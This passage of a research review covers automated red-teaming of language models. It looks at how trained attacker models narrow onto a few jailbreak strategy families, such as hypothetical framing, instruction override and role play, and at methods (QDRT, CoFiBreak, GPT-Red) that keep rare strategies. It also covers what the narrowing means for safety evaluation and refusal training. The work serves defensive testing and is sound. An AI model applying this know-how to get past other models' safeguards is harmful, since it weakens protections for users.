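The attackers lost 37–39% of their spread, or 28–32% after matching for length, while becoming far more successful. By the last update, they succeeded on every goal within eight attempts in all three runs. The share of near-identical pairs among attacks on the same goal rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

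ADR rose before it fell. It reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2, so these attackers were briefly more varied than the untrained model. Run 1's ADR was still above 1 after eight updates, when its first-attempt success was already 42%. A developer who used the attacker from this stage as a teacher would have had one that succeeded less often than later versions but used more varied attacks.

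Tava chose when to stop after seeing that ADR was clearly low in all three runs, partly for budget reasons. Stopping this way can exaggerate an effect, and the final checks only partly guard against this because about half to three quarters of their attacks were identical to those from the preceding checkpoint. But a later run with a new seed and the same number of updates ended at 0.55, so the stopping point probably doesn't explain the narrowing.

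### A smaller share of many more successes

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven strategy families. The next table pools the three runs and compares the first three updates with the last three. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Family | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 14.4% (78) | 63.2% (3,549) |
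| Format transformation | 53.2% (288) | 15.7% (882) |
| Instruction override | 16.8% (91) | 7.7% (432) |
| Contextual manipulation | 10.4% (56) | 11.1% (623) |
| Role play | 3.9% (21) | 2.2% (124) |
| Obfuscation | 0.6% (3) | 0.1% (6) |
| Authority claims | 0.7% (4) | 0.0% (2 at most) |
| All successes | 541 | 5,616 |

Role play's share fell by almost half, but the number of successful role-play attacks rose about sixfold. The attackers made 13,824 attempts in each period, so the rise didn't come from running more attacks. Authority claims may be the only strategy that succeeded fewer times in the later period, and with about four successes at the start, that drop could be chance.

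Shares of successes also differ from shares of attempts. In the follow-up paper, Tava reports that hypothetical framing made up about 7% of all attacks in the first three updates and, averaged over the runs, 59% in the last three. Combined with the table, these figures imply that the success rate rose from roughly 8% to 43% for hypothetical framing and from roughly 4% to 37% for the other six families together. By the end, the attackers tried those six families less than half as often but got more than four times as many successes from them.

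Nearly every family improved in counts, which matter most to a developer running these attackers directly. But for a developer collecting a fixed number of successes to train a student, the shares matter. A training set of 600 successes from the last three updates would contain about 13 examples of role play and, more likely than not, no obfuscation. The same number from the first three updates would contain three or four examples of obfuscation.

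No person checked the automatic labels, so the small families could consist partly of mistakes.

### Similar spread, different strategies

Runs 1 and 3 finished with the same ADR of 0.63 but used very different mixes of strategies. At the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of run 1's successes, and no other family exceeded 9%. Run 3's successes were 32% hypothetical framing, 30% contextual manipulation, 19% format transformation and 17% instruction override. The Hill number of order 2, which expresses diversity as an equivalent number of equally common families, was 1.6 for run 1 and 3.9 for run 3. As teachers, the two attackers would provide very different training data, and ADR would not show the difference.

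ADR can fall even when the mix of strategies becomes more balanced. In one run, the attacker narrowed without dropping families. The Hill number of order 2 rose from 2.5 to 3.6 families during training, but attacks within the same family became more alike, with the average distance between those on the same goal falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

### Does training the target cause the narrowing?

The first three runs had no control, so they couldn't show whether the target's training caused the narrowing. A target that learns to refuse most attacks might leave the attacker with only a few that work. In the follow-up, Tava repeated the experiment once with a fixed target and once with the attacker's learning rate halved.

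| | Target also trained | Fixed target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Same, matched for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed just as much against a fixed target, and sooner, so narrowing doesn't require training the target. Training the target may delay the narrowing, but with one run of each, the difference in timing could be chance. The first two versions were set up identically until the second update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point.

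Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity mainly by slowing the attacker's learning. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 50–60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 with the lower learning rate and 0.87 with the normal rate and a trained target. Only a few checkpoints fell in that range, but they don't suggest that an attacker that learns more slowly keeps more diversity at the same level of success.

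The records also show that one opening can dominate by the end of a run with only a small advantage over the others. With the trained target, a single four-word opening rose from at most 16% of attacks around the middle of the run to more than 83% in the last four updates. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. The attacker had nearly stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time. This resembles the invented case of strategy C, which lost its share while remaining useful, although an opening isn't a strategy.

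This pattern fits the explanation that rewards amplify whatever works slightly better, though Tava did not test it by changing the reward or by measuring how an update alters the probability of particular attacks. If the explanation held for whole families, a family overrepresented among one update's successes should grow in the next. The original three runs don't fit this well, since the correlation between overrepresentation and growth was only −0.01 to 0.15, but it was 0.30 to 0.65 in the three later runs. Reinforcement may act mostly on narrower patterns, such as openings, which the family labels don't track.

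### When supervised training widens an attacker

Lee and colleagues' retrained attacker kept both its success and its diversity at most settings. The retraining replaced the reward with a maximum-likelihood loss and used prompts from the attacker's whole history instead of its current output. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this result whether imitation alone repairs the damage done by reinforcement learning.

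Tava's figures suggest how much the training history alone could broaden a student. In run 1, families other than hypothetical framing made up 21% of successes at the last update but 35% over all 24 updates. In run 2, the figures were 37% and 56%. A student that perfectly copied the full record of either run would therefore be broader than the attacker at the end of that run. In run 3, the figures were 68% and 67%, so copying the full record would not make the student broader.

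Supervised training can also narrow an attacker. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful questions it had generated before fine-tuning. Its new questions were less diverse than those from a version that was only shown a few of the successful questions as examples, and the two had about the same success rate. The training questions all came from the fixed, original model, so there was no earlier training stage with more varied questions to recover.

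None of these experiments separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. A developer could do so by training one student on a full record of attacks and a second on an equally large sample from the last few updates of that record, then training both further with a reward for success. Labelling the students' strategies after each stage would show where the rare ones disappeared.

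## Which designs keep rare strategies?

In the cases so far, the student or its training determined how often it used each strategy. A developer can instead set these frequencies by labelling every training example with its strategy and requesting strategies by label during a test.

### Asking for a strategy by name

If the developer requests strategies A, B and C equally often and the student always uses the requested one, C's share rises from 2% in the pool to one third. If the student uses C in only a fraction h of the attacks where C is requested, and never in others, C's share is h/3, which is still above 2% as long as h is above 6%.

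The rare strategy needs its own label, though. Suppose the developer's list has one label for both A and C and another for B. Requesting the two labels equally often gives C about 1.1% of the attacks, roughly half its share in the pool, because C is still rare within its label. Labels also don't add examples, so if filtering has left one C attack among 600, the student can learn little from the label except to repeat that attack.

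Labelling attacks by strategy takes some work. *JailBound* (2026) combined several public collections of attacks, used a language model to relabel them by attack type, risk category and domain, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter generator on about 100,000 labelled examples. The format labels that Liang and colleagues used take no extra work, but they identify only the teacher, so they can't single out a rare strategy within one teacher's attacks.

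Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model suggest 20 disguises for each goal instead of using a fixed list. However, the reward depended only on the attack's format and success, so training did not penalise an attacker for ignoring the suggestion.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* gives some idea of how well attackers follow such requests. It adds invented personas and short descriptions of randomly assigned strategies to an existing search method. This made the mix of strategies in working prompts much more even, and a chi-square measure of departure from equal use fell from 6.38 to 1.87. Role play still typically made up 30–50% of working prompts. The attackers may have drifted back to it, or it may have succeeded more often. The wider search also raised the number of queries to the target per goal, from 56 to 90 for a 70-billion-parameter attacker and from 37 to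 169 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Labels help in reinforcement learning too. Without them, a group of 16 attacks seldom includes C, and successes with A make C less likely. If C succeeds 5% of the time, only 1.6% of groups contain a successful C attack. When all 16 attacks carry C's label and the attacker follows it, that rises to 56%, and C attacks compete only with each other.

### A grid and several attackers

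Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), the method of Wang and colleagues, builds on this idea. Each label names one cell of the grid described earlier, which combines a risk category with an attack style. After supervised training, the attacker receives a label at each step of reinforcement learning, and its reward is the expected value of

(probability of the requested category) × (probability of the requested style) × (harmfulness of the response).

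Judge models supply all three numbers. The reward is the product of these numbers, so a successful attack in the wrong style gets a low reward. For example, if harmfulness and the category probability are both 0.9, the reward is 0.73 when the style probability is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.1.

QDRT also stores past attacks and trains on them again. It keeps a separate store for each cell, so an attack can only displace another of the same category and style. A single store that discarded its least harmful attack whenever it was full would tend to lose less effective strategies. QDRT also trains four attackers and divides the styles among them, regularly reassigning each style to an attacker that already produces it often.

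The table shows how much of the grid each attacker covered against targets from 2024. Both supervised attackers were trained with a loss designed to preserve variety.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without labels | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Supervised, with labels | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
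| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Labels alone raised the supervised attacker's coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points, enough to match or beat the GFlowNet, which used reinforcement learning but no labels. The GFlowNet's prompts drew more harmful responses, though, so its QD-score was higher on Llama (80.2 to 64.0), Gemma (77.0 to 66.3) and, marginally, Qwen (101.3 to 101.1).

QDRT's near-complete coverage shows that its attackers can produce almost every style in almost every category, but not how often their attacks match the labels they are given. Coverage also includes only the listed styles, so an attacker could fill all 154 cells and still lack a strategy that the list omits. Of the 11 styles, slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects are mostly matters of wording, and another is a plain request with no disguise.

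### Rewarding difference from earlier attempts

A reward can also encourage variety without naming any strategies. Beutel and colleagues developed an early reward of this kind in 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. They first separated choosing a goal from writing the attack. A language model turned existing data or a few examples into thousands of goals, each with its own test of success, so that the attacker could not keep returning to the easiest goal.

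They then had the attacker make several attempts at each goal in sequence, with access to its earlier attempts. From the second attempt on, they multiplied the reward for success by one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, so an attack had to be both new and effective. In one version, they removed information about the goals from the embeddings before measuring similarity, so that the comparison would reflect style.

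The table shows their results for unsafe content, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Attacker | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without further training | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Separate goals | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals and difference from earlier attempts | 0.38 | 86% |
| Same, with difference measured on style | 0.48 | 79% |

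Separating the goals recovered much of the diversity but lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. Measuring difference by style added more diversity but lowered the success rate by another ten points. Results varied a lot across the three training runs of each method, so the gain from 0.31 to 0.38 could be due to chance.

The attackers also rarely achieved their assigned goals. By the goals' own tests, the attacker trained with separate goals succeeded 15% of the time, and the two trained on sequences succeeded 3% of the time. The success rates in the table come instead from a general classifier of harmful text. During training, the success reward averaged this classifier's score with the score on the goal's own test, so an attacker could get half the reward by eliciting some other kind of harm. In a separate prompt injection experiment, where the goal's test was the only measure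 of success, the attackers trained on sequences succeeded 35–42% of the time.

This design is useful for a distilled attacker because a strategy doesn't need a name to earn a reward. But the reward doesn't depend on which strategies the teachers used, so a student could score well by replacing C with strategies that none of them used. The student would then be more diverse, but its retention of C would fall to zero.

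### Rewarding what the group neglects

CoFiBreak, the method of Song and colleagues, combines a list of strategies with a measure of difference. For each goal the attacker writes a group of multi-turn attacks, and a judge labels the strategies in every turn. If pᵢₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in attack i, and p̄ₖ is the average of these shares over the group's successful attacks, the coarse part of the diversity reward is

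−Σₖ pᵢₖ ln p̄ₖ + 0.3 Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ.

The first sum is large when an attack uses strategies that the rest of the group rarely uses. The second slightly favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies, and it is zero for an attack that uses only one.

Suppose all 16 attacks in a group succeed, 15 using only A and one using only C. If attacks were rewarded only for success, the attacker would learn nothing from this group. The coarse reward is 2.77 for the C attack and 0.06 for each A attack, so training makes C more likely. The reward can't make C more likely if no attack in the group uses it. It also can't if the C attack fails, because only attacks above a set level of effectiveness earn diversity rewards.

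The fine part of the reward discourages repetition within a strategy by measuring how far an attack's embedding, corrected for the goal, is from those of other attacks in the group and of earlier attacks.

Song and colleagues compared CoFiBreak with nine other attackers. The strongest of these, SEMA, is also trained by reinforcement learning. CoFiBreak uses SEMA's measure of effectiveness but adds the diversity rewards. At equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts use the list of 397 strategies, which is separate from the list used in training, so CoFiBreak's higher counts don't merely reflect learning its own labels.

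This is among the best evidence that a training objective can widen an attacker's range of strategies. It still doesn't measure retention, because an attacker with twice as many strategies as SEMA could lack some that SEMA uses.

The extra variety didn't generally reduce success. With ten attempts per goal on one standard set, CoFiBreak succeeded on 71.0% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA. Against GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak did worse than SEMA on that set (20.0% vs. 26.9%) and better on another (35.2% vs. 23.3%).

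Smaller tests, with 30 goals and Llama 3.1 8B as the target, show what each part of the reward contributes.

| | First-attempt success | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Without the coarse part | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| Without the fine part | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Without the effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

Without the threshold, the attacker became more varied by writing attacks that failed. The fine part had the larger effect on distance, as expected, because it rewards distance directly. These figures measure embeddings, so they don't show how many strategies the coarse part added. Success within five attempts fell from 93.3% at the reward weight chosen for the main experiments to 73.3% at about twice that weight.

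Song and colleagues describe the fixed list as a limitation because the coarse reward can't account for strategies that emerge during training. They suggest grouping attacks automatically instead, but warn that this might make training unstable.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares ways of sorting prompts into "species" by similarity, so that an evolutionary search can draw on several groups at once. The groups depended heavily on the definition of similarity. One definition, based on whether two prompts implied each other, produced a few large groups that mixed unrelated topics. In every version the best prompts became less diverse during the search, and keeping more species did not reliably keep the best prompts more diverse. An algorithm that maintains many groups may therefore still lose strategies if its groups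 don't correspond to strategies.

### When a diversity reward breaks training

Padmakumar and colleagues tested a simpler diversity reward on their general-purpose attacker in April 2026. They first collected attacks from the untrained model. During training, they gave each new attack a higher reward if its embedding was, on average, less similar to those of the collected attacks.

Adding the diversity reward worked fairly well in one setting, which used a single pass over the data and Qwen3-8B as both target and judge. Success on the training goals fell slightly, success on unseen goals rose, and successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. In another setting, with three passes and Gemma 3 12B as target and judge, training collapsed and the attacker succeeded very rarely. This setting had been the best one without the diversity reward. Padmakumar and colleagues weighted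 the two rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

Even where the reward worked, the researchers couldn't identify any new features in the attacks by reading them. A calculation from the similarities that Song and colleagues measured suggests why. If the reference attacks pursue the same goal and use strategies A, B and C in the pool's proportions, an A attack has an average similarity to them of 0.71 and a C attack 0.65. Switching from A to C therefore lowers similarity by only 0.06, while keeping A but drifting to a different goal lowers it by about 0.37. The attacker gains about six times as much by abandoning its goal as by changing its strategy. The reward for success has to prevent this, which is harder when the judge is lenient.

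### One attacker or several?

Wang and colleagues argue that training a single attacker restricts coverage. Wallace and colleagues use a single attacker, GPT-Red, and rely on varied targets instead of a set of specialists.

Most of the evidence for using several attackers comes from one comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a set of attackers with the same loss as a single GFlowNet attacker, without labels or a grid-shaped store. On three small, older targets, the set covered more of the grid and had a higher QD-score than the single attacker. Adding the grid-shaped store improved both measures, and adding labels improved them further.

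This shows that several unlabelled attackers can be better than one, but not that a labelled attacker needs others alongside it. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attackers in the full method on Gemma 2 9B but did not test a single attacker. Two attackers covered 96% of the grid with a QD-score of 91.3. Four and eight both covered 98%, with QD-scores of 93.9 and 99.6. With four attackers, changing only how often they exchanged styles moved the score between 87.3 and 93.9, so two attackers may be as good as four, but eight seem to be better.

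The attackers in these experiments were also copies of GPT-2, a very small model from 2019 that may struggle to learn 11 styles at once. GPT-Red started from the larger GPT-5.5. With a larger model, the remaining advantage of specialists would be that they don't share weights. Training one specialist on A can't damage another's ability to write C, but in a single model it might, even with labels.

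Wallace and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments for GPT-Red with a single target, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They say that adding many targets that resist different kinds of attack gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's particular weakness. This is plausible, but they report no strategy counts for either the single-target or the many-target setup.

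They also trained an early version against nine fixed targets and tested the attacks found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which they interpret as a sign of diverse strategies. It could equally be a sign of diverse wording, since an attacker can use the same strategy against every target and adjust the details until each attack works. Some attacks would also fail on a second try against the original target.

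Wallace and colleagues report that the finished model's attacks on the same task looked diverse "from qualitative inspection". GPT-Red also responded well to examples and to general guidance about strategy, so a developer could request a rare strategy in words, much as with a label, but would still have to know that the strategy exists. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider, and that it has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations than on other prompt injections.

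*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared the strategies of an attacker trained alongside its target with those of an attacker trained alone. A language model assigned each attack one of 35 strategies. The effective number of strategies, calculated from entropy, was 4.6 for the attacker trained alongside its target and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

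In Tava's comparison, by contrast, an attacker narrowed about as much against a changing target as against a fixed one. Tava measured the spread of embeddings rather than the number of strategies, and each condition had only one run, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they make it risky to assume that a changing target will preserve variety by itself. Yun and colleagues also restarted the attacker after each change and pooled the prompts from every stage, which preserves strategies that a later attacker might abandon.

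Training against a changing target also favours different strategies from those a distilled student should preserve. Once the target has learned to resist a strategy, the attacker gains nothing by using it and has a reason to drop it, even if it still works on other models. But Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker were generally better than earlier ones, even against old versions of the target. This suggests the attacker kept enough useful strategies to defeat those old targets, though not necessarily the same strategies that earlier attackers used.

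No experiment has compared QDRT, CoFiBreak and GPT-Red directly, and a comparison would be awkward because their attackers have different tasks. QDRT's attackers receive only a broad risk category and choose the specific goal themselves, CoFiBreak's attacker receives a specific harmful request, and GPT-Red mainly attacks agents through the material they read. For now, the argument for specialists is strongest when the models are small and the strategies are known. A developer with a large model could try labels first and add a specialist only for a strategy the shared model fails to produce.

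### Keeping the teachers

The surest way to keep the teachers' rare strategies is to keep using the teachers after training the student. A developer can run the student on all goals as a first pass, which takes little compute, and run the teachers on a smaller sample of goals.

Song and colleagues counted the tokens used to write one attack, including any calls to the target and judge. Four trained attackers that run locally, including CoFiBreak, used 122 to 760 tokens. Six attackers that call other models used 1,200 to 84,122. Crescendo, which escalates over several turns, used 26,536, about 40 times CoFiBreak's 666.

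Suppose the student uses as many tokens per attack as CoFiBreak and each teacher uses as many as Crescendo. Writing 5,000 attacks with the student then takes 3.3 million tokens. Adding 50 attacks from each of the three teachers in the running example roughly doubles the total, to 7.3 million, and these 150 attacks have a 95% chance of including C. Using the teachers for all 5,000 attacks would take 133 million tokens.

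Sampling more from the student sometimes takes no more tokens than using the third teacher. If the student's retention of C is 0.1, it needs about 1,500 attacks to find C with the same 95% probability, which takes 1.0 million tokens. The third teacher needs 50 attacks and 1.3 million tokens. But the student's 1,500 attacks also need 1,500 sets of answers and verdicts, and if the student has lost C completely, none of those attacks will find it. The developer usually doesn't know in advance whether the student has lost C.

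Running the teachers only on goals where the student failed would miss every goal on which both A and C work. The developer would know that the target is vulnerable on those goals, but not that it is vulnerable to C. Running the teachers on a random sample of goals avoids this problem. One attack on each of 150 goals is also better than 50 attacks on each of three goals, because teachers may use a rare strategy on only a few kinds of goal.

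This arrangement loses some of the convenience of distillation, because the developer has to maintain several attackers, and some may not work on every target, as with AutoDAN and commercial models. In return, the developer can keep checking the student against the teachers' attacks. When a teacher uses a strategy that the student doesn't, the developer can collect more examples of it, label them and train the student again.

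## What does it cost to miss a rare strategy?

Whether keeping the teachers is worth the money and effort depends on how the developer uses the attacks. If the developer uses them to estimate how safe a target is, a student that lacks a strategy can make the target look safer than it is. If the developer uses them to train the target to refuse similar attacks, the target may remain vulnerable to any strategy missing from the training data.

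### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a student makes 3,000 independent attacks on a target and none succeeds. If the student's true success rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule when none of n patients has a particular side effect, which puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects.

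The 0.1% limit applies to the student's own mix of strategies. If strategy C makes up a share π of the student's attacks, the limit on C's success rate is 0.1% divided by π.

| Student's use of C | Expected C attacks in 3,000 | Upper limit on C's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 100% |

If the student uses C in 0.1% of its attempts or fewer, the test sets no useful upper limit on C's success rate. If the student never uses C, 3,000 failures are equally likely whether C always works or never does.

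Even for the strategies the student does use, 3,000 attacks may provide far fewer independent tests. If the attacks cover 30 randomly chosen goals, and attacks on the same goal always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the share of goals where the target fails is then 9.5%. Judging errors matter less here, since a judge that detects only 80% of successes raises the original limit from 0.1% to 0.125%.

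A success rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 successes in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how such risks grow with the number of queries, using the probability that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour. The method assumes that queries in deployment are of the same kinds as those in the test, which may not hold if the student has lost C. If real attackers used C in 2% of a million attempts and it worked half the time, they would succeed 10,000 times, ten times the limit from the clean test. C's share could also rise well above 2% once people learned that it worked.

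### A narrow attacker on new targets

Results from 2024, on models that are now old, show how misleading a narrow test can be. Lee and colleagues trained several attackers against Gemma 2B, had each write 1,024 prompts, and tried the prompts on ten other models. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up writing almost identical prompts. The table compares it with their retrained GFlowNet attacker and with an attacker that had seen only five example prompts. It shows the share of each attacker's prompts that drew a toxic response, averaged over five runs.

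| | Gemma 2B (training target) | Mistral 7B | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed attacker | 98.5% | 90.8% | 0% |
| Retrained GFlowNet | 85.2% | 66.6% | 23–77% |
| Shown five examples | 18.3% | 25.5% | 8–27% |

A developer who relied on the collapsed attacker would have found no failures in nine of the ten new models. When 1,024 attempts produce no successes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, but the GFlowNet attacker succeeded at least 23% of the time on each of those models. Even the attacker trained only on examples found failures in all of them.

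The collapsed attacker did better than the others on Mistral, so a narrow attack can transfer well if the new target shares the weakness. That attacker was an extreme case, since it had little more than one prompt left. Losing a strategy with a 2% share would usually change a success rate far less.

Lee and colleagues also rescored their attacker's varied stored prompts on a new target and retrained the attacker on those that now passed. This worked much better than using the original attacker unchanged. A developer who stores only the attacks that work on the current target can't recover others that would work on a later one. *SoK* (2026), which compares jailbreak attacks across models, similarly notes that prompts can fail on the model used to develop them and still get past a less protected one.

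### Training a target on the attacks

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy fine-tuned against the retrained GFlowNet was the most robust to the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. None of the other copies could withstand the GFlowNet's prompts.

In 2025, Yun and colleagues ran a similar test on four small targets and added their own attacker, which they trained against a changing target. They trained each copy of a target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that each copy then blocked, averaged over the four targets.

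| Source of training prompts | Ordinary RL attacks | RL attacks with novelty reward | GFlowNet attacks | Changing-target attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary RL | 100.0% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| RL with novelty reward | 86.6% | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| Changing target | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

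Targets fine-tuned on one attacker's prompts blocked at least 97.9% of that attacker's attacks on average, whichever attacker was used. A developer who trained and tested with the same attacker would have thought all four defences nearly perfect. But the targets trained on ordinary reinforcement-learning attacks let through 55% of the changing-target attacks.

The best-known figures from this experiment come from one target, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Changing-target attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time after training on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time after training on changing-target prompts. The first figure had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points over three runs. The averages across all four targets, 28.1% and 0.2%, are more reliable and differ by almost as much.

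Yun and colleagues also report an average defence rate over six attackers, which was 39.6% without fine-tuning, 81.5% after training on ordinary reinforcement-learning prompts, 91.0% with GFlowNet prompts and 99.7% with changing-target prompts. These averages make the weaker defences look better than they are, because two of the attackers were so ineffective that the original targets already blocked about 98% of their prompts.

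The broader prompts were useful for other models too. Yun and colleagues used the prompts collected against Qwen2.5 1.5B to fine-tune nine larger models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Every model fine-tuned on changing-target prompts blocked at least 97% of attacks, while those fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts blocked between 56% and 99.7%.

### Unfamiliar jailbreaks

A target trained against a narrow attacker can improve on several benchmarks and still have a weak spot. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target, Qwen2.5 7B, in alternation with an attacker that had come to rely on a few fictional framings. They then tested the target on four public sets of attacks, including DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online.

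| Attack success rate | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained with 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

With the larger attacker, the attack success rate fell by 93% on WildGuardTest but only 39% on DAN. Each result comes from one training run, but three shorter runs gave an average success rate of 22.9% on DAN, so the weakness doesn't seem to be due to chance. A competing method, AdvGame, reduced the rate on DAN to 10.3% for the same model, so the remaining weakness was not inevitable. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain it, but they don't compare how varied the two methods' training attacks were.

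In Tava's follow-up experiment, hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% of the successful attacks used to train the target over the first six rounds. The attacker also relied more and more on this family of strategies, yet its success rate kept rising and reached 57–65% against the updated target. Besides narrow training data, the problem may be too little training, since each update used at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 optimisation steps.

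Developers can also train a separate filter to recognise attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that a filter trained continually on attacks from an evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter tested. It describes existing filters as trained on fixed datasets. The advantage could come from more varied attacks, more recent attacks, or more training data.

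### What these experiments leave mixed together

None of these experiments isolates the effect of losing a rare strategy, because the attack sets also differed in topic, wording and the method that produced them. A target trained mostly on requests for people's whereabouts, like the GFlowNet prompts described earlier, might fail on hateful requests because it never learned to refuse that topic, even if the attacks use no new strategy. DAN jailbreaks likewise differ from requests for thriller scenes in much more than strategy.

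In a cleaner experiment, the developer would fine-tune two copies of a target on the same number of attacks with the same goals, include strategy C in only one of the training sets, and then attack both copies with C. If C made up 2% of 1,024 prompts, about 20 examples would differ. Those 20 might be enough to teach the target to resist C. If they were too few to make a difference, or if the target learned to resist C from examples of A and B, then a student that lost C would be no worse for this kind of defence training, although it would still miss C in an evaluation.

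### The case for a narrow student

Some narrowing is reasonable. Some strategies are rare because they fail, and a student that drops them wastes fewer attempts. Tava compared each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. During the first half of training, attacks whose closest match had succeeded were 13–14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others. An attacker therefore has reason to concentrate on what worked before, but it can still give up attacks that work. One of Tava's attackers nearly stopped using openings that still succeeded about half the time.

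A narrow attacker may also be better if the developer only wants to know which goals a target can be made to pursue. In Tava's first experiment, the untrained attackers succeeded on 15–23% of goals within eight attempts. The trained attackers were narrower but succeeded on every goal.

Attacks that take little compute also allow many more attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied repeated attempts at the same harmful requests on medium-sized open models. About 10,000 attempts were enough to succeed on most of the 400 requests, but some still failed. A student that uses little compute per attempt could find many failures this way without any rare strategies.

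However, more attempts don't always help. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested an attack optimised on one small model and transferred to others. The risk rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. The level it reached depended on the quality of the attack and the robustness of the target rather than on extra computation. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) notes that simple single-prompt attacks increasingly fail as models improve, while attackers who adapt to refusals remain a credible threat. A student that writes each attack in a single pass may therefore be least useful on the strongest targets.

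People and other attackers can find some of the strategies that a distilled red-teamer misses. Experienced human red-teamers supplied most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding outside jailbreaks to a target's training even if the attacker stays narrow. This works only if the other testers miss different strategies. A second team that began with the same popular strategies could easily miss C too.

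### When the student finds more

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the budget. Suppose a target has 100 weaknesses, each a combination of a goal and a strategy that works on it. Common strategies expose 80 of them and rare strategies the other 20. Each attack by the student or a teacher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing each common weakness. A teacher's attack also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing each rare one, while the student has lost the rare strategies completely.

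Suppose writing one attack takes 1 unit with the student and 40 with a teacher, roughly the ratio between CoFiBreak and Crescendo. If getting and judging the target's answer takes another 10 units in either case, one complete test takes 11 units with the student and 50 with a teacher. *SoK* also found that token use varies substantially between attack methods, so the real ratio for writing attacks could be very different.

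If an attacker makes N attempts, the expected number of weaknesses it finds is

80 × (1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ) + 20 × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ),

where r is 0.0002 for the teachers and zero for the student. The last column of the table divides the budget equally between the student and the teachers.

| Budget | Student only | Teachers only | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 units | 51 | 17 | 37 |
| 110,000 units | 80 | 78 | 84 |
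| 1,100,000 units | 80 | 100 | 98 |

With the smallest budget, the student finds three times as many weaknesses as the teachers because it makes 1,000 attempts to their 220. With the middle budget, the student has found nearly everything it can, the teachers have nearly caught up, and using both is the best of the three choices. With the largest budget, the teachers find about 20 weaknesses that the student will never find.

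The cost of testing an attack can matter as much as the cost of writing it. If the target's answers and the judge's verdicts were free, the student could make 40 attempts for each one by a teacher. At 100 units per attack instead of 10, that number would fall to 1.4. The student's advantage is therefore smallest when the target is expensive to run or people have to check the results.

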